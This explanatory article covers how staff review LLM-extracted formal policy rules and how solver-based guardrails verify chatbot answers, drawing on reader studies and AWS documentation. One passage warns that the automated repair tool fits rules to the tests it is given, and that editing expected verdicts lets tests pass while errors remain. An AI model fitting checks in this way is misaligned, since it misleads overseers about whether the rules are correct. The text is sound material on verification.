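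Researchers had long claimed that formal rules are easy for people to understand. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors. A vendor makes the same kind of claim by promising that a policy's owner can read and approve the extracted rules, and customers can ask who has tested it.

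### How trained readers misread "if"

Most eligibility rules are "if ... then" statements, and psychologists have studied for decades the mistakes people make with these in ordinary language. A British research project in the 1990s, announced in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, aimed to find out whether people make the same mistakes in formal notation.

The project used Z, a notation for specifying software. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, reports four experiments with 120 people who all knew some Z and had training in logical deduction. They had used Z for four and a half years on average and worked without time pressure. In the experiment on "if", each task gave a rule and a fact and asked what followed. One of the four possible answers was that nothing followed.

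The table applies the four types of inference to Rule 1, "if *full_time* and *months* ≥ 12, then *eligible*", though the original tasks concerned colored shapes and computer systems:

| Fact about the employee | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She meets both conditions | She is eligible | Yes | 98% |
| She is not eligible | She fails at least one condition | Yes | 83% |
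| She fails a condition | She is not eligible | No | 85% |
| She is eligible | She meets both conditions | No | 73% |

Vinter and colleagues probably swapped the labels of the last two percentages in their summary, so they are given the other way around here. They write that the last type of inference caused the most difficulty, and the results of their statistical model support this.

Both fallacies come from treating "if" as "if and only if", and both can hide errors in a policy model. A reviewer who concludes that part-timers are ineligible won't notice that Rule 1 doesn't settle whether they are eligible, and so won't ask whether the company meant "only". A reviewer who reads the rule in both directions also won't notice if the extraction has reversed it.

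In one experiment, readers did better with realistic material (90% correct) than with abstract shapes (79%), which is a reason to use names like *full_time* rather than single letters. But in the other three experiments, readers of abstract material did better on many tasks. Realistic names can lead people to rely on what they already believe, and Vinter and colleagues saw signs of this in the answers. A human resources officer who knows that part-timers get no leave may read that into a rule that doesn't contain it. She is asked because she knows the policy, but that knowledge can also keep her from noticing what the formula leaves out.

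The direction of a rule also matters. In one example, a missile system has the rule that if the missile's position differs from the target's, the report is a miss. Given a report of a hit, the reader has to conclude that the positions match. Vinter and colleagues built a model from their data that predicts a 4.4% chance that an expert will fail to do this. The same formula gives about 21% for a novice. If the rule instead states that a report of a hit means that the positions match, the predicted failure rates fall to 0.5% and 2.9%. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the second lets the reader apply the rule forward. These figures are all predictions, and the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in the answers, but they fit the near-perfect scores in the first row of the table.

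Many participants who got a task wrong gave the same wrong answer. In an earlier pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team can miss such errors even when its members check each other's work, because a second reader is liable to misread the rule in the same way as the first.

A later classroom study of Z had similar results. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Scores fell as the questions required more than recall. The students were taking a course on specification and verification, so people without any training would presumably do worse.

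### Words that resemble English

Readers make further errors with temporal logic because they have to keep track of when each condition applies. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which describes what must be true over a sequence of states. They began the study after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the notation in a talk and neither he nor the audience noticed.

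Over two years they collected answers from students in a university logic course and from 29 researchers who had used the notation before. The tasks included putting formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud (2022) | 24% | 47% |

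Every group made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, which is a reason to ask a policy's owner to review rules rather than write them. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven, and the formulas were short.

One recurring mistake was to overlook that "x until y" in linear temporal logic requires y to happen at some point. About half of the students in the 2021 group got this wrong, and so did nine of the eleven who thought aloud. In everyday English, "employees keep their health insurance until they return from leave" can be true even if an employee never returns.

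Other readers added or dropped an "always". One formula meant that if a red light is on in the first state, it will be on again three states later. Several readers thought it applied whenever the light is on, which would require an "always" in front. Readers also often applied a correct condition one state too early or too late.

Familiar words made one of these problems worse. The 2021 students used a version of the notation in which the keyword "after" means "in the next state" and applies to whatever follows it. Some students put it between two conditions, as they would in a normal sentence, and the software accepted the result but gave it a different meaning from the one they intended. Greenman and colleagues replaced the keyword with "next_state" for the next group, which seemed to help. A policy model translated into English can mislead staff in the same way, because they will read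 "if", "or" and "unless" as they use them in conversation.

People can also paraphrase a formula correctly while misunderstanding it. A student can turn "Red until Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" just by copying the words. Greenman and colleagues therefore added questions in which students saw a particular sequence of states and judged whether it satisfied the formula. Similarly, a reviewer who can restate a rule in her own words may still be wrong about how it applies to a particular employee.

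Siu and colleagues later reanalyzed the answers to these questions. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, which concerned sequences that violated the formula. They see the exception as the same bias toward approval that they found in their own experiment, and they also cite signs of it in the experiments on Z. The effect was much weaker in the reanalyzed answers, and these participants judged only one sequence at a time, whereas the capture-the-flag players had to consider every possible plan.

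### Food-safety law in everyday words

Those experiments used mathematical or programming notation, which a company need not show its staff. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) tested something closer to a policy review. Gherkin is a language software developers use to describe behavior in short scenarios that begin with "Given", "When" and "Then". For example, given a dried whole egg product, when someone analyzes it, then it must contain no more than 5% water.

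Two language models, Claude and Llama, each turned 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin. Ten software engineering students at the University of Ottawa compared the results with the law. Each student assessed 12 of the 60 specifications and each specification had two readers, which makes 120 assessments. The students rated five qualities on five-point scales:

| Quality | Highest rating | One of the two highest ratings |
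|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the provision | 75% | 95% |
| Clarity | 90% | 100% |
| Completeness | 75% | 94% |
| One purpose per scenario | 82% | 93% |
| Time saved | 68% | 92% |

These ratings are less favorable than they sound, because the second-highest rating for completeness still means that minor details are missing. In 30 of the 120 assessments, the reader thought that the specification had left something out, and even a minor omission in a logical rule can reverse the verdict.

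The written comments were more critical than the ratings. Of 105 comments, 64 pointed to a possible problem and 41 expressed approval or suggested alternatives. Readers reported 8 entirely missing requirements, 13 missing clauses, and 16 cases of content that the law did not support. One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid on the assumption that it is at 20 °C. The specification had the system reject any measurement until the liquid was at that temperature. Both readers objected to that scenario, and one said that adjusting the measured volume by calculation would be more practical.

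In another case, the law requires certain labels to show the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before the name of the Canadian company. The specification omitted these phrases. Both readers noticed a problem but described it differently.

Nobody knows how many errors the readers overlooked, because Hassani and colleagues had no set of correct specifications to compare with. They consider omissions the most dangerous kind of error and think reviewers notice invented content more easily. They did not measure this, but it makes sense because a reader can see an invented warning message on the page but has to go back to the law to discover that a clause is missing.

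They also found no reliable difference between the ratings of the two readers in each pair. This means only that neither reader was consistently stricter than the other. Two readers could object to entirely different specifications and still produce this result, so it doesn't show whether a second reader catches the same problems as the first.

### From game boards to leave policies

Siu and colleagues decline to apply their 45% figure to working conditions, and it is a poor guide to how many leave rules human resources staff would get right. Their participants had to imagine every route across a grid over time, whereas Rule 1 concerns one employee and has no sequence of events. Reviewers of a leave policy can also compare the rule with the original sentence, and they know what the terms mean. The results on "if" come from a task closer to reviewing leave rules, and readers were right in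 about 80% to 90% of cases.

But those readers had years of practice with formal notation, and each task contained a single rule. A policy model can contain hundreds, some with several conditions and exceptions. Vinter and colleagues did not test nested conditions. The students who read the food-safety specifications could also ask the researchers to explain the law, which most reviewers can't do. On the other hand, lawyers might have found problems that the software students missed.

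The bias toward approval may be stronger when fewer of the rules are wrong, although none of these experiments tested this. Half of the capture-the-flag specifications were invalid, whereas most of the rules in a decent first draft are right. A reviewer who has just approved forty correct rules has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

The bias seems likely to carry over, since it appeared with different notations and among both trained and untrained readers. The weak link between confidence and accuracy also seems likely to carry over, though the evidence for it comes mainly from one experiment with only 13 experienced readers. The exact error rates almost certainly do not carry over.

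No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often policy staff, lawyers or clinicians notice that a formal rule is wrong. The nearest work includes *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system that checks contracts against an organization's policies and lets legal experts correct its rules. It recounts three successful repairs from building and testing the system, including one to a rule whose conditions were each right but whose formula combined them too broadly. People can evidently repair such a rule once they know where the error is, but these repairs do not show how many wrong rules the experts had approved.

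*Beyond the Syntax* (2026) asked security experts to judge network intrusion detection rules written by language models and to say whether they would use each rule unchanged. The experts often complained that the rules were not specific enough and would set off many false alarms. Because they were experts in the technology that the rules control, their ability to criticize the rules is weak evidence that people who have never worked with a formal language could do the same.

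*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports a small trial in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification, unaware that it contained three planted errors. All three raised concerns about the ethical problem, surveillance of users, but only the programmer noticed the security flaw. Nobody clearly identified the logical contradiction, though the programmer came close. The evidence is anecdotal, since there were only three readers and the specification apparently contained no formal logic, but it fits the idea that people notice what their profession has taught them to look for.

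Even a fairly good reader misses some errors in a large policy model. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 200 rules are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones, leaving three. A second reviewer who was equally good and made independent mistakes would reduce that to about one. But if both reviewers read "if" as "if and only if", they may approve the same three rules, so how a company organizes the review matters as much as how many people take part.

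## Organizing a review by people who know the policy

A benefits manager may misread an "if ... then" rule, but she can usually tell whether a particular employee should get parental leave. A review can use this knowledge by asking her to decide cases instead of approving formulas. She needs an assistant who can operate the software and run a solver, and both need access to the policy's owner when the text is unclear. The work has six steps:

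1. Trace every rule to the sentence it came from, and every sentence to its rules.
2. Read each rule in structured English.
3. Judge concrete scenarios, especially at the limits of each rule.
4. Write questions and answers, each with the verdict it should receive.
5. Describe errors in plain language, so that software or a specialist can repair the rules.
6. Run every test again after each change.

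The best evidence that such a review helps is a case study by An and colleagues. They had a person revise the policy model that their software had extracted from Ryanair's refund policy, then tested the original and revised versions on 62 items. Roughly equal numbers of items came from the policy's own sentences, a language model, and three people who wrote questions and answers.

| | Before the review | After the review |
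|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |

The review helped in both respects, although the revised model still approved fewer than half of the correct answers. With only 18 wrong answers in the test, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 19%. The person revising the rules worked with about two-thirds of the items and could have adjusted the rules to fit them. An and colleagues don't describe this person's training, so the result doesn't show that a benefits manager could have done the same work.

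### Tracing rules to sentences

Since February 2026, AWS's software has linked each extracted rule and variable to the document it came from. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) presents the links as a way for users to review rules using text they already know.

The links appear in what AWS calls a fidelity report. The software splits the document into short numbered statements and shows how many rules and variables each one supports. The reviewer can select a rule to see the statements behind it, or go through the statements in order. Any statement or rule without a link needs a closer look. Keeping the original document open also helps, because a condition that is lost when the software splits the text won't be in the list.

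The report also contains two overall scores between 0 and 1. The coverage score indicates how much of the document the policy model represents, and the accuracy score indicates how faithfully the rules match the document. Each rule has its own accuracy score, which can come with a written justification of up to 1,024 characters, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyRuleReport*.

AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyFidelityReport*, a reference page for programmers, defines the overall scores but doesn't explain how the software calculates them. AWS says the operation that produces the report calls language models, so the scores are probably a language model's judgments, and they are certainly not proofs. An accuracy score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the rules are right, or that the guardrail will give the right verdict 95% of the time.

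Reviewers can read the rules with the lowest scores first, but a high score is no reason to skip a rule, since a model that misread a sentence during extraction may misread it again when it grades the result.

AWS suggests showing the list of statements to the people who wrote the document, so they can verify the policy model without reading formal logic. The list is a good way to find missing rules. But a statement about "at least twelve months" with one rule beside it looks the same whether that rule contains `>=` or `>`. To find that kind of error, they need to know what the rule requires.

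### Reading rules in structured English

The software described by An and colleagues can display each rule in two ways, as a formula for specialists or in structured English for everyone else. Fixed templates produce the English. One of AWS's sample rules is

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

A template turns `=>` into "if ... then" and `>` into "is more than", and fills in a phrase for each variable: "If the employee works full time and the number of months of service is more than 12, then the employee is eligible for parental leave." An and colleagues use templates because a language model might add or change something. Correct templates can't drop a condition, and they always produce the same sentence from the same formula.

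A reviewer who sees "more than 12" next to the policy's "at least twelve months" has a fair chance of noticing the error. But a phrase such as "works full time" hides a description that sets the limit at 40 hours a week, so the description should appear beside the rule. A condition that mixes "and" with "or" can also become ambiguous when written on one line. "If the employee works full time and has a year of service or is a manager" has two readings, although the formula has only one. Putting each part on a separate, indented line removes the ambiguity.

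Readers of structured English can also misread "if" as "only if". A template could add a sentence to each open rule, such as "This rule alone does not settle what happens to other employees." That seems likely to help, but nobody appears to have tested it. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people were no more accurate with English text than with raw formulas, so a company shouldn't rely on this step alone.

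### Explanations written by a language model

Template sentences are stiff, and a language model can write a more readable explanation. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six language models 15 software requirements, five times each. For each requirement, they asked for a temporal logic formula and a short explanation linking phrases in the requirement to parts of the formula. The explanations were meant for developers without training in formal methods.

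Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand and found about three quarters correct. They conclude that the explanations made the formulas easier to understand, but report no test with readers. They acknowledge that explanations may not be enough for non-experts and recommend adding a tool that draws a formula as a timeline.

One requirement shows why an explanation can mislead. It allowed manual override of a control system except during two special conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong formula, with the timing details omitted here, meant "If automatic control is selected and neither special condition is active, then manual override is permitted." This formula doesn't prohibit an override during the special conditions, because when one of them is active, the "if" part is false and the formula is true whether or not override is permitted.

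Suppose the language model then explains its formula as "Manual override is permitted except during the two special conditions." This explanation matches the requirement but not the formula, so a reviewer who compares it with the original text finds no difference and approves the rule. This is a serious risk whenever the model that wrote the formula also explains it, because the explanation may describe what the rule was supposed to mean. Newcomb and Ochoa did not count how often this happened. A template sentence would not contain the word "except", which would give the reviewer a chance to notice the error.

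An earlier tool, nl2spec, divides the explanation into smaller pieces. As Newcomb and Ochoa describe it, a language model lists pairs, each matching a phrase in the requirement to part of the formula. The user can correct one pair, and the model rewrites the formula using the correction. In the leave policy, the mistranslation of "at least twelve months" as `months > 12` would be much easier to question in a pair than in a paragraph of prose.

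The user still has to understand the small piece of formula, so a benefits manager would need a template translation of it. Because a language model writes both the pairs and the final formula, software should confirm that each piece in the list occurs in the formula.

### How a solver generates scenarios

A scenario describes one possible person or event, such as a full-time employee with 18 months of service who is eligible for leave. To generate one, the software gives the policy model to a solver with no claim to check. The solver returns an assignment of values that satisfies all the rules, and the software displays it. Adding a condition that excludes this assignment makes the solver return a different one.

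Excluding one assignment at a time is slow, because the next scenario may be the same employee with 19 months of service, and the one after that with 20. Varying the conditions that the rules depend on works better. Rule 1 involves three yes-or-no questions: whether the employee works full time, has at least twelve months of service, and is eligible. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the rule excludes only one, a full-time employee with enough service who is not eligible. The solver can produce an example of each of the other seven. Ten such questions have 1,024 combinations, so for a realistic policy the software has to choose which scenarios to show.

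AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* says that the software first shows the scenarios it rates as most likely to be wrong, but doesn't explain how it ranks them. If a scenario could really happen, the reviewer selects a thumbs-up, and the software saves it as a test. Otherwise, the reviewer selects a thumbs-down and adds a comment explaining what is wrong. The scenarios come directly from the rules, without a language model translating a question first, so a wrong scenario suggests an error in the rules.

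In AWS's example scenario, a full-time employee with three months of service is eligible for parental leave under a policy that grants leave after twelve months. AWS takes a thumbs-down on this scenario as a sign of a missing or incorrect rule. But the scenario is possible even if the rules were extracted perfectly, because the written policy doesn't cover people with less than twelve months of service. The reviewer has found a gap in the wording, which only the policy's owner can fill.

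The thumbs-up question also misses some errors. Suppose managers may grant or refuse leave to part-time employees, but Rule 1 is missing the condition "full time". The software shows a scenario in which a part-time employee with 18 months of service is eligible. The reviewer correctly approves it because it could happen, but the rule now wrongly *guarantees* her leave. A scenario in which her manager refuses would reveal the error, but the solver will never generate it because it contradicts the faulty rule.

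The assistant can avoid this problem by showing only the facts and asking the reviewer for the outcome: eligible, not eligible, or not settled by the policy. The solver then tests whether the rules allow each outcome, and the assistant compares the result with the reviewer's answer. For the part-time employee, the reviewer answers "not settled" and the solver returns "eligible", which exposes the error. Showing no proposed answer may also reduce the reviewer's bias toward approval.

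An and colleagues did not measure how well people without training in logic judge scenarios. In user studies of related tools, including TiCoder for programmers and VeriPlan for people making plans, participants did not review rules extracted from a policy.

### A boundary error and its repair

To see how a scenario exposes an error, suppose someone changes one symbol in Rule 1. The policy grants leave after "at least twelve months", but the rule now is

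`(=> (and full_time (> months 12)) eligible)`

An employee with 18 months of service gets the right result, as does almost everyone else. A randomly chosen scenario is therefore unlikely to reveal the error. The assistant doesn't know which rule is wrong either, but can have software produce an alternative for every comparison in the policy model by exchanging `>` with `>=` and `<` with `<=`. For each pair, the solver looks for a case that satisfies one version and violates the other. Here the query is

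`(and (=> (and full_time (> months 12)) eligible)`
`(not (=> (and full_time (>= months 12)) eligible)))`

An "if ... then" rule is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't. An employee violates the second version only if she works full time, has at least twelve months of service and isn't eligible. Such an employee satisfies the first version only if she has no more than twelve months. The only solution is *full_time* true, *months* = 12 and *eligible* false.

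The assistant removes the outcome and asks the reviewer: "An employee works full time and has exactly twelve months of service. Is she eligible for parental leave?" The reviewer checks the policy and answers yes. The faulty rule leaves the question open, so the assistant replaces `>` with `>=` and tests the neighboring values as well:

| Months of full-time service | What the policy sentence settles | Faulty rule | Repaired rule |
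|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Nothing | Not settled | Not settled |
| 12 | Eligible | Not settled | Eligible |
| 13 | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |

If the reviewer answers "not eligible" for 11 months, she is assuming an "only" that the sentence doesn't contain, and the question goes to the owner.

### Choosing between two readings of a sentence

The same kind of query can settle what an ambiguous sentence means. In the park policy, the senior's limit on credits was $20.97 if "final admission" included tax and $19.06 if it didn't.

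The assistant keeps all the park's other rules and has the solver look for a number of credits that one reading allows and the other doesn't. The number has to be more than 19.06 and no more than 20.97. The park sells credits in lots of five, so if the visitor uses whole lots, the number must be 20. The owner then decides whether this visitor may use 20 credits, and that decision determines the formula.

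If the solver proves that no such case exists, the two readings are equivalent under the other rules, and the owner doesn't need to spend time on them. If the case is absurd, such as an employee who has worked longer than they have been alive, the policy model is missing an obvious fact. The assistant adds it and runs the query again.

AWS's software already does something similar with chatbot answers. When language models produce conflicting translations of an answer, the software returns up to two scenarios showing how the translations differ. A policy team could compare two drafts of a rule the same way by running them through Z3. The second reading has to come from elsewhere, because Z3 can only compare the formulas it receives. Having several language models formalize the sentence separately is an easy way to get candidates, though they may all miss the same reading.

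### Writing questions with expected verdicts

Scenarios test only the rules. To test the translation as well, the reviewer writes a question, an answer that the chatbot might give, and the verdict the answer should receive. In AWS's example, an employee who has worked "2 years full-time" asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. The expected verdict is "valid", and the test fails if the software records her 2 years as 2 months instead of 24.

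The reviewer should decide on the correct verdict before running each test. A useful set of tests includes wrong answers, values at every limit, each exception, and questions that the policy leaves open, for which the right verdict is "satisfiable". Real questions from staff are better than invented ones because they contain the abbreviations and vague dates that cause translation errors.

When a test fails, AWS recommends checking the translation first. If the variables have the right values, the fault is in the rules. An and colleagues found that the type of result also helped them locate errors. Ambiguous or missing translations usually meant that a variable needed work. The result "impossible", which means that the premises contradict the rules or each other, consistently revealed conflicting rules.

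A failed test can also tempt people to change the test instead of the rule. With the faulty version of Rule 1, the check returns "satisfiable" instead of the expected "valid" for the answer "Yes, you are eligible" when an employee has exactly twelve months of service. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* lists two common causes of this mismatch: the answer is incomplete, or the policy has unnecessary rules. It suggests completing the answer or, if incomplete answers are acceptable, changing the expected verdict to "satisfiable". Here, changing the verdict would make the test pass but leave the boundary error in place. Only the policy's owner should be able to change an expected verdict, and the owner should record the reason.

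### Correcting rules in plain language

When the reviewer finds an error, she can describe it in ordinary English. AWS's software passes her comment to a language model, which proposes changes to the rules, variables or descriptions. Someone then accepts or rejects the changes.

The proposal can contain a new error. In an example in AWS's troubleshooting guide, the source document requires "12+ months" of service, but the extracted rule grants leave to every full-time employee. The repaired rule adds the missing condition as `(> tenureMonths 12)`, which repeats the boundary error by excluding employees with exactly twelve months. A sample instruction elsewhere in the guide has the same error ("more than 12 months of tenure"), so even a perfect translation of it would be wrong. Reviewers can lower this risk by adding a case to each comment, such as "An employee who works full time and has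 exactly twelve months of service is eligible."

In June 2026 AWS introduced a function that repairs rules automatically. It takes the policy model, the source document, the saved tests and, optionally, written feedback. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, the function proposes a change, simulates its effect on the tests and revises the change if tests still fail. This usually takes one to a few minutes.

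In AWS's demonstration, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that she qualifies for parental leave. The expected test result is "invalid", but the actual result is "valid", because the only relevant rule grants leave to anyone with six months of service. AWS suggests this feedback: "Add a rule that explicitly makes part-time employees ineligible for parental leave."

Following the suggestion literally would make the policy model contradict itself. The existing rule would still make her eligible and the new one would make her ineligible, so the result would be "impossible". The saved test would still fail, because its expected result is "invalid", and the software would have to try again. To avoid the contradiction, the software also has to add "full time" to the existing rule.

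### Running every test again

Before the user accepts a repair, AWS shows the changed rules as formulas and the result of each saved test before and after the change. AWS writes that if the failing tests now pass and the others still do, "you can accept with confidence." How confident the user should be depends on the tests. AWS's demonstration has four, which many wrong policy models could pass.

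The repair software also changes the rules to pass the tests it is given, so passing those tests is then weaker evidence that the rules are correct. The company should keep some tests in a separate file and run them only after the software has finished, much as An and colleagues held back about a third of theirs. The reviewer needs the changed rules in structured English, since she can't judge formulas.

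As a further check, the assistant can query the solver for a case that the old policy model allows and the new one excludes, and then for a case that only the new one allows. After the repair of Rule 1, every difference should involve a full-time employee with exactly twelve months of service. If the solver also finds an employee on probation whose eligibility has changed, the repair made a change that nobody requested.

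AWS recommends generating a new fidelity report as well and comparing the accuracy scores, since a lower score may mean that the repair departs from the source document. A large drop deserves attention, but a small one may not mean much if a language model assigns the scores. An unchanged score doesn't show that the repair was right.

### Rules that no scenario can reveal

Generated scenarios can only include facts that the policy model has variables for. Suppose the extraction skipped the sentence on page 40 of the handbook that excludes unpaid sabbaticals from an employee's length of service. If the model has no variable for sabbaticals, no scenario will include one. The reviewer sees a scenario in which a full-time employee with fourteen months of service is eligible, and she correctly judges that this can happen. Nothing in it gives her a reason to think of page 40, so she could approve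 any number of such scenarios without learning that a rule is missing.

The fidelity report may show the skipped sentence as a statement without rules. As a second safeguard, the reviewer can write down difficult cases before she sees any extracted rules, so that the rules don't influence her reading of the policy. Complaints, appeals and questions that staff had to pass on to a supervisor are good sources. The tests will then include the case of an employee who returned from a four-month sabbatical.

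AWS's results list parts of a text that the software recognized as relevant but couldn't translate. If "four months on sabbatical" appears in that list, the policy model has no way to represent it. The reviewer should check the list even when the test passes, because a verdict of "valid" covers only the parts that the software translated.

### Testing the reviewers with seeded errors

A reviewer who approves every rule without checking produces the same record as one who has carefully checked an error-free policy model. To tell them apart, the assistant can plant errors in a copy of the model and count how many the reviewer finds, a method called error seeding. Clark and Katz used planted errors to test automatic checkers. The same method works for people, although no published trial seems to have used it with policy staff.

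Software can create the errors by changing one comparison symbol, condition, exception or rule direction at a time. The solver then confirms that each change alters the rule's meaning and produces a case that shows the difference. Without this step, the assistant might mark a reviewer's approval of a harmless change as a mistake.

Suppose the assistant plants 20 errors in a policy model with 200 rules, and the reviewer finds 14 of them along with 7 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, an estimate of the number of real errors is

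*N* = *r* × *S* / *s*,

where *r* is the number of real errors found, *S* the number planted and *s* the number of planted errors found. Here *N* = 7 × 20 / 14 = 10, so about three real errors probably remain.

This figure is rough, because a reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, especially if a real error comes from a sentence that the reviewer and the language model misread in the same way. The method doesn't test whether the reviewer notices missing rules unless the assistant also deletes some.

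The assistant should count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find all 20 planted errors. Reviewers should know from the start that the copy contains errors, though not how many or where. This is fairer to them and may make them less likely to assume that the next rule is correct. After the exercise, the assistant discards the copy, corrects the real errors in the original, and has the solver confirm that no planted error got into it.

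Knowing which types of errors a reviewer misses is more useful than knowing how many she misses. Suppose the 20 planted errors include five of each type, and she finds all five reversed rules, four shifted boundaries, four lost conditions and only one lost exception. Reading all 200 rules again would probably not help her much. The assistant should instead go through the exceptions in the source document and prepare a case for each one, so that she has to decide, for example, whether an employee on probation gets leave.

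## Checking an answer and acting on the verdict

After people have reviewed the policy model, the guardrail can check the chatbot's answers against it. In ARc, the Answer Verifier does this. Suppose a visitor tells the park's chatbot that she is a senior, wants to come in the low season and has a budget of $35.40. She asks whether she can visit, and the chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

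### From sentences to premises and claims

A language model first translates the question and answer into the policy model's variables. It returns one or more pairs, each made up of premises and a claim. This exchange produces a single pair:

- Premises: `(and (= ageClass SENIOR) isLowSeason (= totalAdmissionFund 35.4))`
- Claim: `(not isEntryAllowed)`

Here the premises come from the visitor and the claim from the chatbot, but a chatbot's answer can also contain premises. An and colleagues give the example "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", where the first half is a premise. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, developers can mark which text came from the user and which from the chatbot, but the software classifies the content as premises or claims. A longer answer usually produces several pairs of premises and claims, and the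 solver tests each pair separately.

### Comparing the translations

One wrong translation can lead to a wrong approval, so ARc has several language models (three in the published tests) translate the same text independently. A solver then compares the translations by meaning, so `(not (< months 12))` and `(>= months 12)` count as the same even though their text differs.

The translation confidence of a pair with premises *P* and claim *C* is

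confidence(*P*, *C*) = (number of translations *T* with *T* ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*) and *T* ⊭ ¬*P*) / *k*,

where *k* is the number of translations, ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ⇒ means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not".

A translation therefore has to meet two conditions to support a pair. Its own pairs, read as "if ... then" statements, must entail "if *P*, then *C*", and they must allow *P* to be true. The second condition excludes translations that contradict themselves, such as one in which a senior both can and cannot enter. Without this condition, such a translation would support any claim about a senior, just as contradictory rules would.

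If all three models produce the pair above, its confidence is 3/3. If one of them misreads the answer and writes `isEntryAllowed` as the claim, the Answer Verifier returns two pairs, the original with a confidence of 2/3 and the misreading with 1/3. ARc requires 3/3 by default, so neither pair passes and the result is "ambiguous translation". A company can lower the threshold, which lets through more correct answers and more mistakes.

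The translations don't have to be identical. Suppose one model leaves out the low season, so its pair means that a senior with $35.40 can't enter at any time of year. This broader statement entails the original one, which therefore still has a confidence of 3/3. The broader statement has a confidence of only 1/3, because the original doesn't entail it. According to AWS, any translation below the threshold adds a finding of "ambiguous translation", so the application still receives a sign that the models disagreed.

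### Thirty-five cents short or six cents to spare

The solver next tests the claim against the park's rules. The result depends on whether the visitor uses credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.13 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
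| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits and $23.13 in cash |
| What she spends with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with 15 credits she can enter and has six cents left. She can't use more than 15, because the limit is $19.06 and the park sells credits in lots of five. The solver finds one situation where she can't enter and another where she can, so the verdict is "satisfiable" rather than "valid".

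An and colleagues gave the same policy, question and answer to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both accepted the answer as valid. Both calculated the price of $35.75 correctly. They also noticed that using credits reduces the discount, but they assumed credits couldn't help without calculating the effect. Credits do lower the price, because buying 15 of them at 60 cents each saves $6, while the smaller discount adds $5.63 to the fee before tax. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one might well do the calculation.

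The six-cent difference also depends on how the park calculates tax. An and colleagues apply the 10% tax to what the visitor spends, which fits the policy's phrase "final expense". If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.13, she would need $35.94 and the chatbot's "No" would be right. The policy's owner would also need to confirm which amount is taxed.

Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong rather than "satisfiable". The visitor asked whether she *can* visit, and she can if she buys credits. The solver treats the number of credits as an unknown fact instead of a choice she can make, so it also includes the case where she buys none. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a "satisfiable" answer is probably fine.

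### The seven findings

ARc can return seven findings. The table lists them in the order in which they take precedence, with *M* for the policy model and ∧ for "and". The last column largely follows AWS's advice but passes more cases to a person:

| Finding | Condition | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits | Split the text and check the parts; if that fails, pass it to a person |
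| Ambiguous translation | Confidence is below the threshold | Ask the user which meaning is right |
| No translation | The models can't express the text in the policy's variables | Serve it as unchecked if it is off topic; otherwise pass it to a person |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P*: the rules rule out the premises | Ask the user about contradictory facts; if the facts are possible, pass it to the policy's owner |
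| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C*: the rules and premises refute the claim | Don't serve it; rewrite it and check again |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C*: the rules and premises entail the claim | Serve it, unless relevant text remains untranslated |
| Satisfiable | *M* ∧ *P* entails neither *C* nor ¬*C* | Rewrite it with the missing condition, ask the user, or pass it to a person |

Most findings come with information that helps the application respond. For "valid", "invalid" and "impossible", the solver returns the rules responsible. For "ambiguous translation", the software returns two competing translations and a situation that fits only one of them. If a manager asks "Can they take leave?" about two employees, the application can use the translations and the situation to ask which employee the manager means.

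A "satisfiable" finding includes one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. The application can compare them to help choose what to do. In the park example, the scenarios differ in the number of credits, so the chatbot can mention credits or ask about them. In the example of the part-time employee who was told she has 20 days of leave, both scenarios can contain the same facts about her and differ only in her eligibility and number of days. Asking her questions can't settle whether the claim is true because the policy doesn't cover part-timers, so the application should pass the case to someone with the authority to decide it.

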